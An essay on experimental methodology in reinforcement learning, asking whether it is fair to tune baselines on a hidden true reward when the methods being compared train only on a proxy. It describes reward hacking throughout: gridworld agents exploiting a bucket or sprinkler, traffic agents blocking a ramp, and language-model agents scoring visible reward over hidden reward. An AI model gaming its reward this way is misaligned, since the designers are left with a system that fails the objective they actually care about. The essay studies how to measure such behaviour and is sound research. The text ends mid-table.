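# Tuning baselines on the true reward: fairness in comparing methods that see only a proxy reward

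## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the benchmarks that know both

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Designers can seldom write down a reward that captures everything they want, so they train on a proxy reward that they can measure. An agent can become very good at earning the proxy reward and bad at the real objective, which researchers call reward hacking. Researchers test remedies in simulated tasks where, unlike in real use, they can compute the true reward, which measures how well the agent met the real objective. Some also use the true reward to choose settings for the methods they compare. Whether such a comparison is fair depends on who had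 access to the true reward, and at what stage.

### Policies, returns and reward functions

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The return of a policy is the reward it collects on average over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathrm{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\big]$$

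Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards, and the factor in front only rescales the total. The formula takes the reward function as an input, so one can train a policy on one reward function and compute its return under another, as every experiment on reward hacking does.

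The true reward is the objective the designers care about, and the proxy reward is the imperfect substitute they train on. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but optimise clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure.

In reward hacking, training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Laidlaw and colleagues define how far it must fall using a reference policy (they call it the base policy), which is a known, acceptable way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if its true return is lower than the reference policy's, since the designers would then have done better to leave things as they were. A mediocre policy that still beats the reference does not count as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues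 also require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also use a broader notion, misspecification, which covers any proxy whose best policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward.

The reference policy has a second job, as an anchor. A common defence against hacking trains the agent to maximise

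$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the R with a tilde is the proxy, D measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and λ is the regularisation coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving. At zero there is no penalty and the agent is free to hack. If λ is very large, the policy stays close to the reference and gains almost nothing. The useful values lie somewhere between, and finding them is most of the difficulty.

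The regularisation coefficient is a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses, unlike the numbers inside a neural network, which training adjusts. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, the size of the network and the length of training. A baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers compare with a new one. Training also involves chance, for instance in the network's initial numbers and the actions the agent tries. A number called the seed fixes these chance events, and researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds and report the mean or the median.

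### A garden with a hidden score

The simplest standard example is a small garden on a grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of toy environments built at DeepMind, none larger than ten cells by ten. The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its cell. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep moving for the hundred steps of an episode. It receives proxy reward for the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, which covers the agent's head when it stands there and makes every plant look watered. The agent therefore gets the highest proxy reward by walking to the bucket and staying there.

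Later versions replace the bucket with a sprinkler. In the version of Laidlaw and colleagues the sprinkler stands at the end of a narrow hallway, and from its cell all the tomatoes look watered although the agent has watered none of them by going there. The true reward counts watered tomatoes; the proxy adds reward for standing in the sprinkler. (Leike and colleagues had mentioned a sprinkler too, but as an innocent case: how should an agent know that the bucket is a cheat, and not a clever device that waters the whole garden? From the proxy alone it cannot know.)

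Leike and colleagues gave each environment a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R*, which it does not. R* measures how well the agent does what the designers want, and they treat it as the "ground-truth" reward. They call an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are the same, because the agent then has the right goal but must reach it under difficulties, and a specification problem if the functions differ, as in the garden. They trained A2C and Rainbow, two standard algorithms of the time, and in the garden both learned to collect high visible reward while scoring poorly on R*.

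Leike and colleagues consider the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a function it never sees. They reply that safety-critical uses are likely to produce this situation, and that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter. More importantly for comparing methods, they note that in real cases R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and the designer has no more access to it than the agent does. The gridworld reproduces this only in part, because its R* is hidden from the agent but available to the experimenter in a few lines of code.

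The suite is nearly nine years old and still in use. Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text for *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and had language models play them without training. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini collected 13.26 points of visible reward and 3.41 of hidden reward, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts left out the purpose of the task, so some gaps between visible and hidden reward may arise because the models weren't told the goal. In the boat race, another of the grids, telling the Qwen model the goal raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96, against an estimated maximum of about 45. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses five of the gridworlds, with a visible reward R and a hidden reward R*.

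### The larger testbeds

Toy grids leave out most of what makes real tasks hard, so Pan and colleagues built pairs of proxy and true rewards on top of existing simulators. Three of these simulators have become standard.

In the traffic testbed, the agent drives some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. An agent trained on the proxy can stop its car on the ramp permanently. This keeps the average speed high because the many cars on the highway never slow down to let anyone merge, but the few cars stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

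In the pandemic testbed, the agent sees test results from a simulated population and then raises, lowers or keeps the level of social restrictions. The true reward weighs health, the economy and political cost. The proxy leaves out the political cost, and a policy trained on it keeps restrictions high even when there are few infections.

In the glucose testbed, the agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Laidlaw and colleagues use a standard measure of the patient's health risk as the true reward, and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues instead describe health risk as the proxy, which omits the cost of treatment. I would not call either version a mistake about diabetes, but the difference shows that a benchmark's designers decide which reward counts as the true one.

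The language-model testbed uses reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer, instead of a simulator. A language model writes answers, a small reward model supplies the proxy reward, and a larger one stands in for the true reward, often called the gold reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy model with 70 million parameters and a larger model with 8 billion. They did not train on the larger model's reward because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

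Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how far the true reward drops in each testbed when nothing restrains training on the proxy. The figures below are median true rewards over five seeds. Higher is better, and the rows have different scales.

| Testbed | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
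| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Every policy in the middle column is hacking by their definition. They call the last column "impossible in practice" and include it as an upper limit on what a method could achieve.

### Training, tuning and grading

An experimenter needs the true reward to fill in such a table, but can compute it just as easily earlier, while still choosing a regularisation coefficient. The true reward can enter an experiment in three ways.

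*Training* on the true reward means that the learning algorithm uses it, or information derived from it, to update the policy. *Tuning* on it means that the learning algorithm sees only the proxy, but the experimenter trains a policy at each of several settings and keeps the setting whose policy has the highest true return. *Grading* with it means computing the true return only after every choice is final.

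Suppose an experimenter trains gardening agents with seven different regularisation coefficients, counts the watered plants for each, and reports the agent with the most. No agent observed the true reward R*, but the experimenter used R* to choose which of the seven to report. The owner of a real garden who could not tell watered plants from plants that look watered could not have made that choice.

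Published experiments mix these uses to different degrees. Pan and colleagues come close to using the true reward only for grading. They train on the proxy, evaluate on the true reward, and take most settings from each simulator's original code where it supplied them. Leike and colleagues report that they needed a good deal of tuning to get their agents to maximise the visible reward, which would also be available in real use. They also ran twenty seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter. Their description of the set-up does not say whether "worst" refers to the visible reward R or the hidden reward R*. If it was R*, the hidden reward helped to select the results.

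The experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues contain all three uses. Their method repairs a proxy by learning a correction from preferences, that is, from judgements about which of two recorded runs is better. Hiring experts to give thousands of such judgements would have cost too much, so they simulated them. The simulated judge prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))}}$$

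where r(τ) is the true return of a run. This is training on information from the true reward, though of a kind that people could supply in real use. For the rival methods that hold a policy close to the reference, they chose the type of penalty and its coefficient by true return, and they say openly that this is "privileged access" which their own method never has. And they graded everything by true return.

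Their statement about their own method holds for the choice of penalty, but it is not quite true of the whole experiment. They set the learning rate and network size of their reward models, both for their own method and for methods that learn a reward from scratch, using a test set of preferences over runs. Some of those runs came from a policy trained on the true reward, so a designer without that reward would not have had them. I doubt this changed the results much, but it shows how easily the true reward can influence choices that nobody thinks of as using it.

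The true reward can enter even earlier, through the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made the reference policy for the tomato garden by training on the true reward and then having the agent act at random a tenth of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward in a garden with fewer tomatoes. Every method that uses the reference policy therefore benefits from the true reward. In the larger simulators, the reference policies imitate human-like driving, actual pandemic measures or a conventional insulin controller, all of which a designer could plausibly have.

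There is little dispute that the true reward may be used to grade agents, which is what the benchmarks are for, but not to train them. Leike and colleagues write that an agent trained by "peeking" at the performance function of their environments would not be progress, though they allow methods that ask people for feedback, provided that none of it concerns the agent's behaviour in the evaluation environment. Their rule does not mention an experimenter who peeks to choose a coefficient, which leaves open whether a fair comparison may allow this for the baseline, the new method, both or neither.

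## How choosing settings by the true reward raises a method's score

An experimenter who has trained a policy at each of several regularisation coefficients has to keep one of them. The obvious criterion is the proxy return, since a designer in real use could compute nothing better, but it almost always leads to the wrong coefficient. Write P(λ) for the proxy return of the best policy under coefficient λ, and D(λ) for that policy's distance from the reference policy. Take a weaker penalty a and a stronger penalty b. Each policy is the best one for its own coefficient, so

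$$P(a) - a\,D(a) \ge P(b) - a\,D(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(b) - b\,D(b) \ge P(a) - b\,D(a)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (b − a)(D(a) − D(b)) ≥ 0, so the policy trained under the weaker penalty is at least as far from the reference. The left-hand inequality then gives P(a) ≥ P(b), so that policy also earns at least as much proxy reward. Real training does not find the exact best policy, so neighbouring coefficients may come out in the wrong order. Still, an experimenter who selects the highest proxy return will tend to choose the weakest penalty on the list, and so the policy most prone to hacking. Selecting by the whole penalised objective, P − λD, does not help, because its best value never rises as λ grows.

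### Why researchers turn to the true reward

The standard way to choose settings in most of machine learning is to test them on a validation set, which is data held back from training. A researcher who trains a program to label photographs, for example, holds back some labelled photographs, tests each setting on them and keeps the best. Anyone with labelled training data can do this, but *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a long guide to running experiments, points out that reinforcement learning has no equivalent general procedure. A proxy reward adds a further difficulty because, however many runs a designer holds back, only the proxy has scored them. The validation set therefore contains the same errors as the training signal.

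Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded runs without acting in the environment, has a milder version of this problem. The recorded rewards are the real ones, but they come from another policy's runs, so they don't directly show how well a new policy would do. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) write in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most papers in the field avoid the problem by running the learned policies in the environment and reporting the best setting, which they call "against the spirit and formulation of offline RL". Choosing a setting from recorded data alone is hard. When they estimated the returns of 90 policies for Atari video games with Fitted Q Evaluation, a standard method that uses only such data, the estimates ranked the policies poorly.

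They also prove that picking the best policy from records is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating a policy's value from records. Suppose someone has a reliable method for picking the better of two policies and wants to know the value of one policy. They add a new starting point to the task with two options: stop at once and collect a known reward r, or follow the policy. If the method picks "stop", the policy is worth less than r, and otherwise it is worth more. Repeating the comparison with different values of r narrows down the policy's value as precisely as they like. Selection therefore can't need far fewer recorded runs than evaluation in the worst case, and the number that evaluation needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Selection can be easier in other cases, and is trivial if all the candidates are equally good. A designer with only a proxy is worse off than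 this, because none of their records contain the true reward.

Researchers also have a respectable motive for tuning baselines on the true reward. A new method looks good next to a badly tuned baseline, and reviewers know it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) advises tuning baselines "to the greatest extent possible". *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a new algorithm seems much better on a simulated moon-landing task than DQN, a widely used algorithm. The DQN baseline is a freely available implementation run with settings chosen for another task, and it does far better after retuning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent already sees the reward used for tuning, but in a reward-hacking benchmark, tuning baselines this well requires the true reward, which the agent doesn't see.

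### Where the true reward enters

The true reward most visibly affects the choice of coefficient, but it can also affect the type of penalty, which saved copy of the policy is used, the network architecture, which seeds are counted, the settings copied from earlier papers and the design of the testbed.

The true reward can influence the testbed before any method is tuned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started most of their policies from a copy of the reference policy. In the tomato garden they followed Laidlaw and colleagues and started from random weights, because training on the proxy did not otherwise produce hacking. To save time they also shortened training and used smaller batches of data, after checking that proxy training still led to hacking and that training on the true reward still came close to the best achievable return. Both checks need the true reward, and they are hard to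 avoid because a benchmark for reward hacking has to contain some hacking. The checks preserve a large difference between bad and good settings, which makes tuning more valuable, though they do not directly raise a tuned baseline's score.

Using the true reward to choose a model's architecture is less visible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used preferences simulated from the true reward to choose the size and training settings of their reward models from 48 combinations.

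Copied settings are easy to overlook because the person copying them never computes a true return. For the pandemic testbed, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reused the penalty and the coefficient of 0.06 that had given the best true reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in offline learning, where the well-known algorithm Conservative Q-learning builds on online algorithms that other researchers had already tuned in the same environments, so some of its settings reflect the environment and not only the recorded data. Default settings in published code also come from earlier tuning of this kind.

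Searching over types of penalty as well as coefficients multiplies the number of candidate settings. In most of their testbeds, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched 28 settings, combining two ways of describing a policy's behaviour, two measures of distance and seven coefficients. Laidlaw and colleagues report only the best coefficient for each type in their main table, which is already a selection, and a reader who then picks the best type from the table makes another.

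During training, the experimenter usually saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Suppose a gardening agent waters tomatoes competently for a while, then learns to exploit the sprinkler for proxy reward. Its last checkpoint is a failure, but its best one by true reward looks like a success, and the experimenter can only identify that checkpoint by counting the watered tomatoes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an algorithm that quickly reaches a high return and then diverges will appear successful if researchers report its maximum return.

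How researchers handle random seeds can also raise a method's score. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much Atari agents vary, describes researchers who choose among models by the highest mean score over several seeds and, less often, by the highest single score. Both practices bias the winner's score upwards. Dropping bad seeds has a similar effect. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that DQN occasionally fails catastrophically in nearly every environment tested, and argues that removing those runs ignores a shortcoming of the algorithm. If hacking appears in only some seeds, the runs dropped for low true reward may be the ones that hacked.

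### Three parts of a reported score

All these choices follow the same rule. Number the candidates, whether they are coefficients, checkpoints or whole configurations, from 1 to m. Let V(h) be the average true return that candidate h would reach over an unlimited number of seeds. The experimenter has only a few seeds, and measures an estimate, written V with a hat. Oracle selection keeps

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in \{1,\dots,m\}} \hat{V}(h)$$

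and the paper reports the estimate for h*. Now let h₀ be the candidate that some rule without the true reward would have picked. The reported score splits into

$$\hat{V}(h^{*}) = \underbrace{V(h_0)}_{\text{score without the true reward}} + \underbrace{V(h^{*}) - V(h_0)}_{\text{tuning gain}} + \underbrace{\hat{V}(h^{*}) - V(h^{*})}_{\text{selection noise}}$$

The tuning gain is real, because a policy trained at h* does earn that much more true reward on any seeds. The only objection is that a designer without the true reward would not have known to choose h*. The selection noise is a measurement error that would vanish with unlimited seeds. The sum does not depend on h₀, but the size of the tuning gain does, so "the effect of oracle tuning" means little unless the report names the rule that oracle tuning replaces.

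In an invented example, a baseline has five candidate penalties. For now the measurements are exact, so there is no selection noise.

| Penalty | 1 (weakest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return | 95 | 80 | 60 | 45 | 41 |
| True return | 5 | 30 | 55 | 48 | 41 |

The reference policy earns a true return of 40. A new method with one fixed setting earns 52.

| Selection rule for the baseline | Penalty kept | Baseline's true return | Tuning gain of the oracle over this rule | New method minus baseline |
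|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy return | 1 | 5 | 50 | +47 |
| Random pick | any (average) | 35.8 | 19.2 | +16.2 |
| Setting fixed in advance | 4 | 48 | 7 | +4 |
| Oracle selection | 3 | 55 | 0 | −3 |

Both methods stay the same from row to row, but the new method wins by a huge, moderate or small margin, or loses, depending on how the baseline's penalty was chosen. The first two penalties lead to hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, since the resulting policies earn less true reward than the reference policy. Even picking a penalty at random does worse on average than keeping the reference policy. The fourth penalty is a cautious choice that a designer might make from experience with earlier tasks. It scores only 7 points below the oracle choice, which suggests that a sensible preset can recover most of the benefit of oracle selection, though the fourth penalty might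 be a poor choice in another task.

The new method's "one fixed setting" also came out of earlier development. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a "designer's curse", in which people who invent an algorithm spend months tuning different versions of it, look for environments where it does well and discard those where it does not. If the new method's designers judged its versions by true return, the figure of 52 also includes a gain from unrecorded tuning.

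### How much of the winner's score is luck

With real measurements the winner's score is also too high on average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the reason as an inequality, and calls the effect maximisation bias:

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max_h \hat{V}(h)\big] \ge \max_h V(h)$$

The largest of several noisy estimates is, on average, at least as large as the best true value. The winning candidate's true value cannot exceed that best value, so its estimate is, on average, at least as high as its own true value. The guide gives the example of 100 or 1,000 identical configurations of one algorithm. The best reported score keeps rising as the researcher adds configurations, because a larger set is more likely to include a luckier one. The guide adds that an inflated baseline score sets the standard too high and may make researchers discard useful ideas.

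The size of the effect is easy to work out for settings that are equally good. Let every setting have the true mean μ, let individual seeds scatter around it with standard deviation σ, and average n seeds per setting. Each estimate is then μ plus an error with standard deviation σ/√n, the standard error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of m estimates has the expected value

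$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max_h \hat{V}(h)\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, e_m$$

where e with the subscript m is the expected largest value among m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.35 for seven, 2.01 for 28 and 2.51 for 100. A search over 28 settings with three seeds each therefore adds 2.01/√3, or about 1.2 seed standard deviations, to the winner's score. The table gives this amount for other designs, again in seed standard deviations.

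| Seeds per setting | 5 settings | 7 settings | 28 settings | 100 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The number of seeds affects the noise more than the number of settings does. Going from 7 settings to 28 raises the noise by half, while going from 3 seeds to 12 would halve it. Unfortunately, researchers whose simulators need a lot of compute save it by running fewer seeds.

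These figures are upper limits in one respect, because the winner's error can never exceed the largest error on the list and equals it only if the settings are equally good. If the five penalties in the example have a seed standard deviation of 6 and three seeds each, the formula for equal settings gives about 4 points of noise. But the third penalty is 7 points better than the next best, so it wins in about 92% of experiments. The winner's measured score averages 55.2 and its true score 54.5, so the noise is only 0.7 points. Having few seeds also lowers the average true score from 55 to 54.5, because the oracle sometimes keeps the wrong penalty and loses part of the tuning gain. Correlated errors reduce the noise too. If using the same seeds for every setting gives the errors a correlation of ρ, the noise shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

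In other respects the normal distribution is too optimistic. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran DQN 250 times with one setting on Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. About 70% of the runs had returns around 20, and the rest around 250. Treating these as exact values gives a mean of 89, though few runs had a return near that. If 28 identical copies of this setting were run with three seeds each, the chance that at least one copy got three good runs would be about 54%, and the best copy's average would be about 214 in expectation. That is again roughly 1.2 seed standard deviations above the mean, as the formula predicts, but here one standard deviation is larger than the mean.

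Reward hacking can split seeds in the same way, if some runs find the hack and others do not. With one of the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried in the traffic environment, five seeds had a median true reward of −1.34 thousand and a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand. Even training on the true reward reached only −0.93 thousand, so that spread must come from one or two runs that scored far below the median.

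### Evidence from classification and from ordinary reinforcement learning

In the classic study of this problem, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared two ways of testing the same classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on thirteen standard data sets. In both, they split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The proper way was to choose the hyperparameters afresh for each test, without looking at the test part. The careless way was to choose them once beforehand, using all the data. This made the classifier look better on all thirteen data sets, although it had only two hyperparameters. On the breast cancer data, the measured error rate fell from 27.47% to 26.28%. In another of their experiments, three different classifiers tested properly on those data were only 0.22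 percentage points apart. The bias from choosing hyperparameters carelessly could therefore easily be larger than the difference between methods that a study is meant to measure.

Cawley and Talbot also tried a version of the classifier with more hyperparameters: a separate scaling number for each input feature. This version includes the simpler one as a special case, so its best possible setting is at least as good. On the heart disease data, which have 13 features, it reached a better value on the criterion that guided the search (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better). But its error rate on new cases was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version, because the search had fitted accidents of the sample.

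Another of Cawley and Talbot's experiments is closer to the tuning gain. A popular protocol at the time chose hyperparameters on each of the first five training sets and used the median of the five choices on all one hundred. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with no overlap between tuning and test cases, and the protocol still gave lower error rates, so overlap alone cannot explain the optimism. The median of five choices is better than the choice a user could make with a single training set. The improvement is real, but that user would not get it. The protocol also favours some methods over others. On the heart data it lowered the error rate of one classifier by 1.01 points and of another by 0.27, so applying it to both does not make the comparison fair.

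Tuning a classifier differs greatly from the reward hacking case because classifier users have labelled data and can tune on it in real use as well as in the laboratory. Most of their tuning gain is therefore legitimate, and the bias is mainly selection noise. When only the proxy reward is observable, users cannot tune on the true reward, so they cannot get this gain.

Two reinforcement learning studies have measured the same bias when the agent and the experimenter use the same reward. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned algorithms on some random seeds, then tested the best settings on five unseen seeds, where scores often dropped significantly. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing up a two-jointed arm, the best settings from one automatic search method performed more than four times worse on the new seeds.

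Patterson and colleagues asked how often such noise leads to a wrong conclusion. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times for every setting, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. Then they drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that had tuned each algorithm separately on each task. With three runs per setting, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on Acrobot and 54% did on a task called Cliff World. These figures were still 22% and 14% with 30 runs, and fell to 1% and zero with 100. Errors were rarer on Cartpole, at 7% with three runs and zero with ten. The algorithms also had different numbers of settings to choose from, 48 for two of them and 72 for the other two. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends trying at least the same number of settings for each method, so that no method wins just because it had more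 to choose from.

### What fresh seeds remove

Experimenters usually deal with selection noise by running the experiment in two stages. They pick a setting with one group of seeds, then measure it again with a new, preferably larger, group. The luck that helped the setting win does not carry over, so the second measurement is correct on average. However, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the first stage may pick a mediocre setting, which the second stage then measures very precisely, with narrow error bars that do not reflect the doubt about the choice. The guide suggests resampling the tuning runs many times, choosing a winner each time, and reporting how much the result varies.

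Neither procedure changes the tuning gain. Running h* on new seeds measures V(h*), but h* was still chosen using the true reward. In the five-penalty example, the baseline averages 54.5 on new seeds and still beats the new method's 52, however many seeds the second stage uses.

Results from Patterson and colleagues show how large a tuning gain can be with most of the luck removed. For each algorithm, they used all 250 runs to find the best setting for each task, and compared it with a single setting chosen for all six tasks. Performance dropped substantially when the algorithms had to share one setting across tasks, in some cases by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One algorithm that had looked reliable did worse than random actions on two of the tasks. The experimenters could see the reward in both conditions, so the drop comes only from giving up the separate choice for each task.

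In the reward-hacking testbeds the gain can be far larger, because the wrong setting lowers the true reward. In the glucose testbed of Laidlaw and colleagues, the best penalised policy scored −47.6 thousand, with a standard deviation of 0.6 thousand between seeds. If all settings varied that little, luck would add at most about 0.7 thousand to the best score in a search over 28 settings with three seeds each. A designer who chose by the proxy, with "no penalty" among the options, would probably have ended up with the unpenalised policy, which scored −599 thousand, so the tuning gain is about 551 thousand.

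## What a win or a loss against such a baseline shows

Tuning a baseline on the true reward gives it a score that a designer could not reach on purpose, so a new method that beats it anyway has passed a harder test than it needed to. Let H be the set of settings that the experimenter tried for the baseline, and V_B(h) the baseline's true return at setting h. Let V_A be the true return of the new method, whose own settings the experimenter fixed without the true reward. Every selection rule for the baseline ends up with some setting s in H, and s cannot be better than the best setting in H. If the new method beats the best one, then

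$$V_A > \max_{h \in H} V_B(h) \ge V_B(s)$$

whether the rule goes by proxy reward, habit or chance. The margin over the best setting is also the smallest margin that the new method could have over the baseline in use. In the five-penalty example, a new method scoring 57 instead of 52 would have won in every row of the table.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on this argument, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a general form of it. If experimenters deliberately handicap their own method and it still wins, the improvement they measure is a lower bound on the improvement under fair conditions, though the experiment does not show how much larger that would be.

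Suppose the baseline uses a penalty to keep its policy close to a reference policy. If H includes a very strong penalty, one of the baseline's policies will be nearly the same as the reference policy, so the baseline's best return will be at least about as high as the reference policy's. A new method that beats the baseline's best return therefore also beats the reference policy, and does not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

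### When the argument holds

The inequality says nothing about settings outside H. Let V_B* be the best true return that the baseline could reach at any setting, tried or not. The margin over the best setting in H is then

$$V_A - \max_{h \in H} V_B(h) = \big(V_A - V_B^{*}\big) + \big(V_B^{*} - \max_{h \in H} V_B(h)\big)$$

The second bracket is the shortfall of the search. It is never negative, so a poor search always favours the new method. *Bandits in Prod* (2026), which studies systems that choose their settings while running, similarly splits the performance lost through that choice. One part depends only on whether the list of candidates contains a good configuration, so no way of choosing from the list can reduce it. On one of the paper's data sets, none of the procedures for proposing candidates found a configuration near the optimum.

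Readers often cannot tell whether a search was wide enough. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed papers on variants of LoRA, an efficient way to adapt a large language model by training small added matrices while the original network stays fixed. Many of the papers that did tune their methods reported only the best result, so it was unclear whether the range searched had included the best settings. Using the same range for every method does not solve this, because the best learning rates for two of the methods that Lee, Ko and colleagues tested differed by a factor of ten. When the best setting found is at the end of its range, the range may be too narrow, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises extending it.

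The new method's settings matter just as much. Suppose it earns 60 at one setting and 20 at the others, and the experimenter kept the 60 after looking at the true returns. If the baseline peaks at 55, the new method's best result beats the baseline's best, but a designer who picked a different setting would get 20. The experimenter can avoid this problem by showing that the new method's worst reasonable setting still beats the baseline's best, though few methods are likely to pass this test. The win then doesn't depend on how either method's settings are chosen.

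Both methods should also have had the same amount of training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and found that two of them could swap ranks as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that shortening experiments on Atari games changes the ranking of algorithms dramatically. When reward hacking is possible, more training is not always an advantage. A baseline that trains for longer than the new method may lose only because it had more time to find the hack. The settings in H should therefore include the length of training. If the experimenter never varied it, the search may have missed the baseline's best policy.

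The margin must exceed the noise. If seeds scatter with standard deviation σ, and the two methods have n_A and n_B independent seeds, the measured difference has a standard error of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}}$$

With σ = 6 and three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so a 3-point win could easily be luck. This risk is partly offset if the paper reports the score that won the baseline's search, because that score is too high on average. Rerunning the winning setting on new seeds removes this offset. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that rerunning also tends to underestimate a method's maximum, so a narrow win over the rerun setting does not establish a win over the best setting. The guide suggests giving both methods the same seeds and reporting a confidence interval for the difference, which needs fewer runs because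 some of the random variation cancels out.

Noise can even reverse which method appears better, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) checks for this directly. For eleven language models on a set of mathematics questions, it tests whether the reported gap between a tuned and a default system has the same sign as a reference gap estimated by simulation. A similar check on a reward-hacking benchmark would need many more seeds than most papers run.

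The experimenter must also have tuned the baseline on the task where they score it. For a penalty coefficient this follows from the objective itself. Multiplying every proxy reward by c multiplies the proxy return by c, so

$$J(\pi, c\tilde{R}) - \lambda D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = c\left[J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \frac{\lambda}{c}\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

and the same policy maximises both sides. Copying a coefficient to a task whose rewards are ten times as large thus weakens the penalty to a tenth, even if everything else is identical. *Learning What to Forget* shows how researchers can handle such differences. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compares ways of making a language model forget chosen material, and gives each method 50 tuning trials on one benchmark. Some of the methods need much smaller learning rates on a second benchmark, where the value from the first would overshoot,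 so the researchers tuned again. They also chose the learning rate at the full length of training, because shorter runs had given an unreliable signal.

### Why a loss settles so little

Suppose the new method loses to the oracle-tuned baseline. What matters in use is its margin over the baseline at h₀, the setting that a rule without the true reward would have picked. Rearranging the earlier breakdown of a reported score gives

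$$V_A - V_B(h_0) = \big(V_A - \hat{V}_B(h^{*})\big) + \text{tuning gain} + \text{selection noise}$$

The bracket is the measured margin, which is negative after a loss. The tuning gain is at least zero if h* really is the best setting, and the selection noise is positive on average. A new method that loses by 3 points is still the better choice in use if the gain and noise add up to more than 3. Far larger reversals are possible. In the glucose testbed of Laidlaw and colleagues, a new method that lost to the best penalised policy by 20 thousand points would still beat the reference policy, and would beat the policy trained on the proxy alone by about 531 thousand.

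A loss shows that the baseline has a setting that performs better than the new method, which is a good reason to look for ways to find that setting. The table gives the conclusions for all four cases. They hold if the conditions above are met and the other method's setting was chosen without the true reward.

| Side tuned on the true reward | Winner | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | New method | The new method beats the baseline under every rule that picks from the searched settings, by at least the measured margin. |
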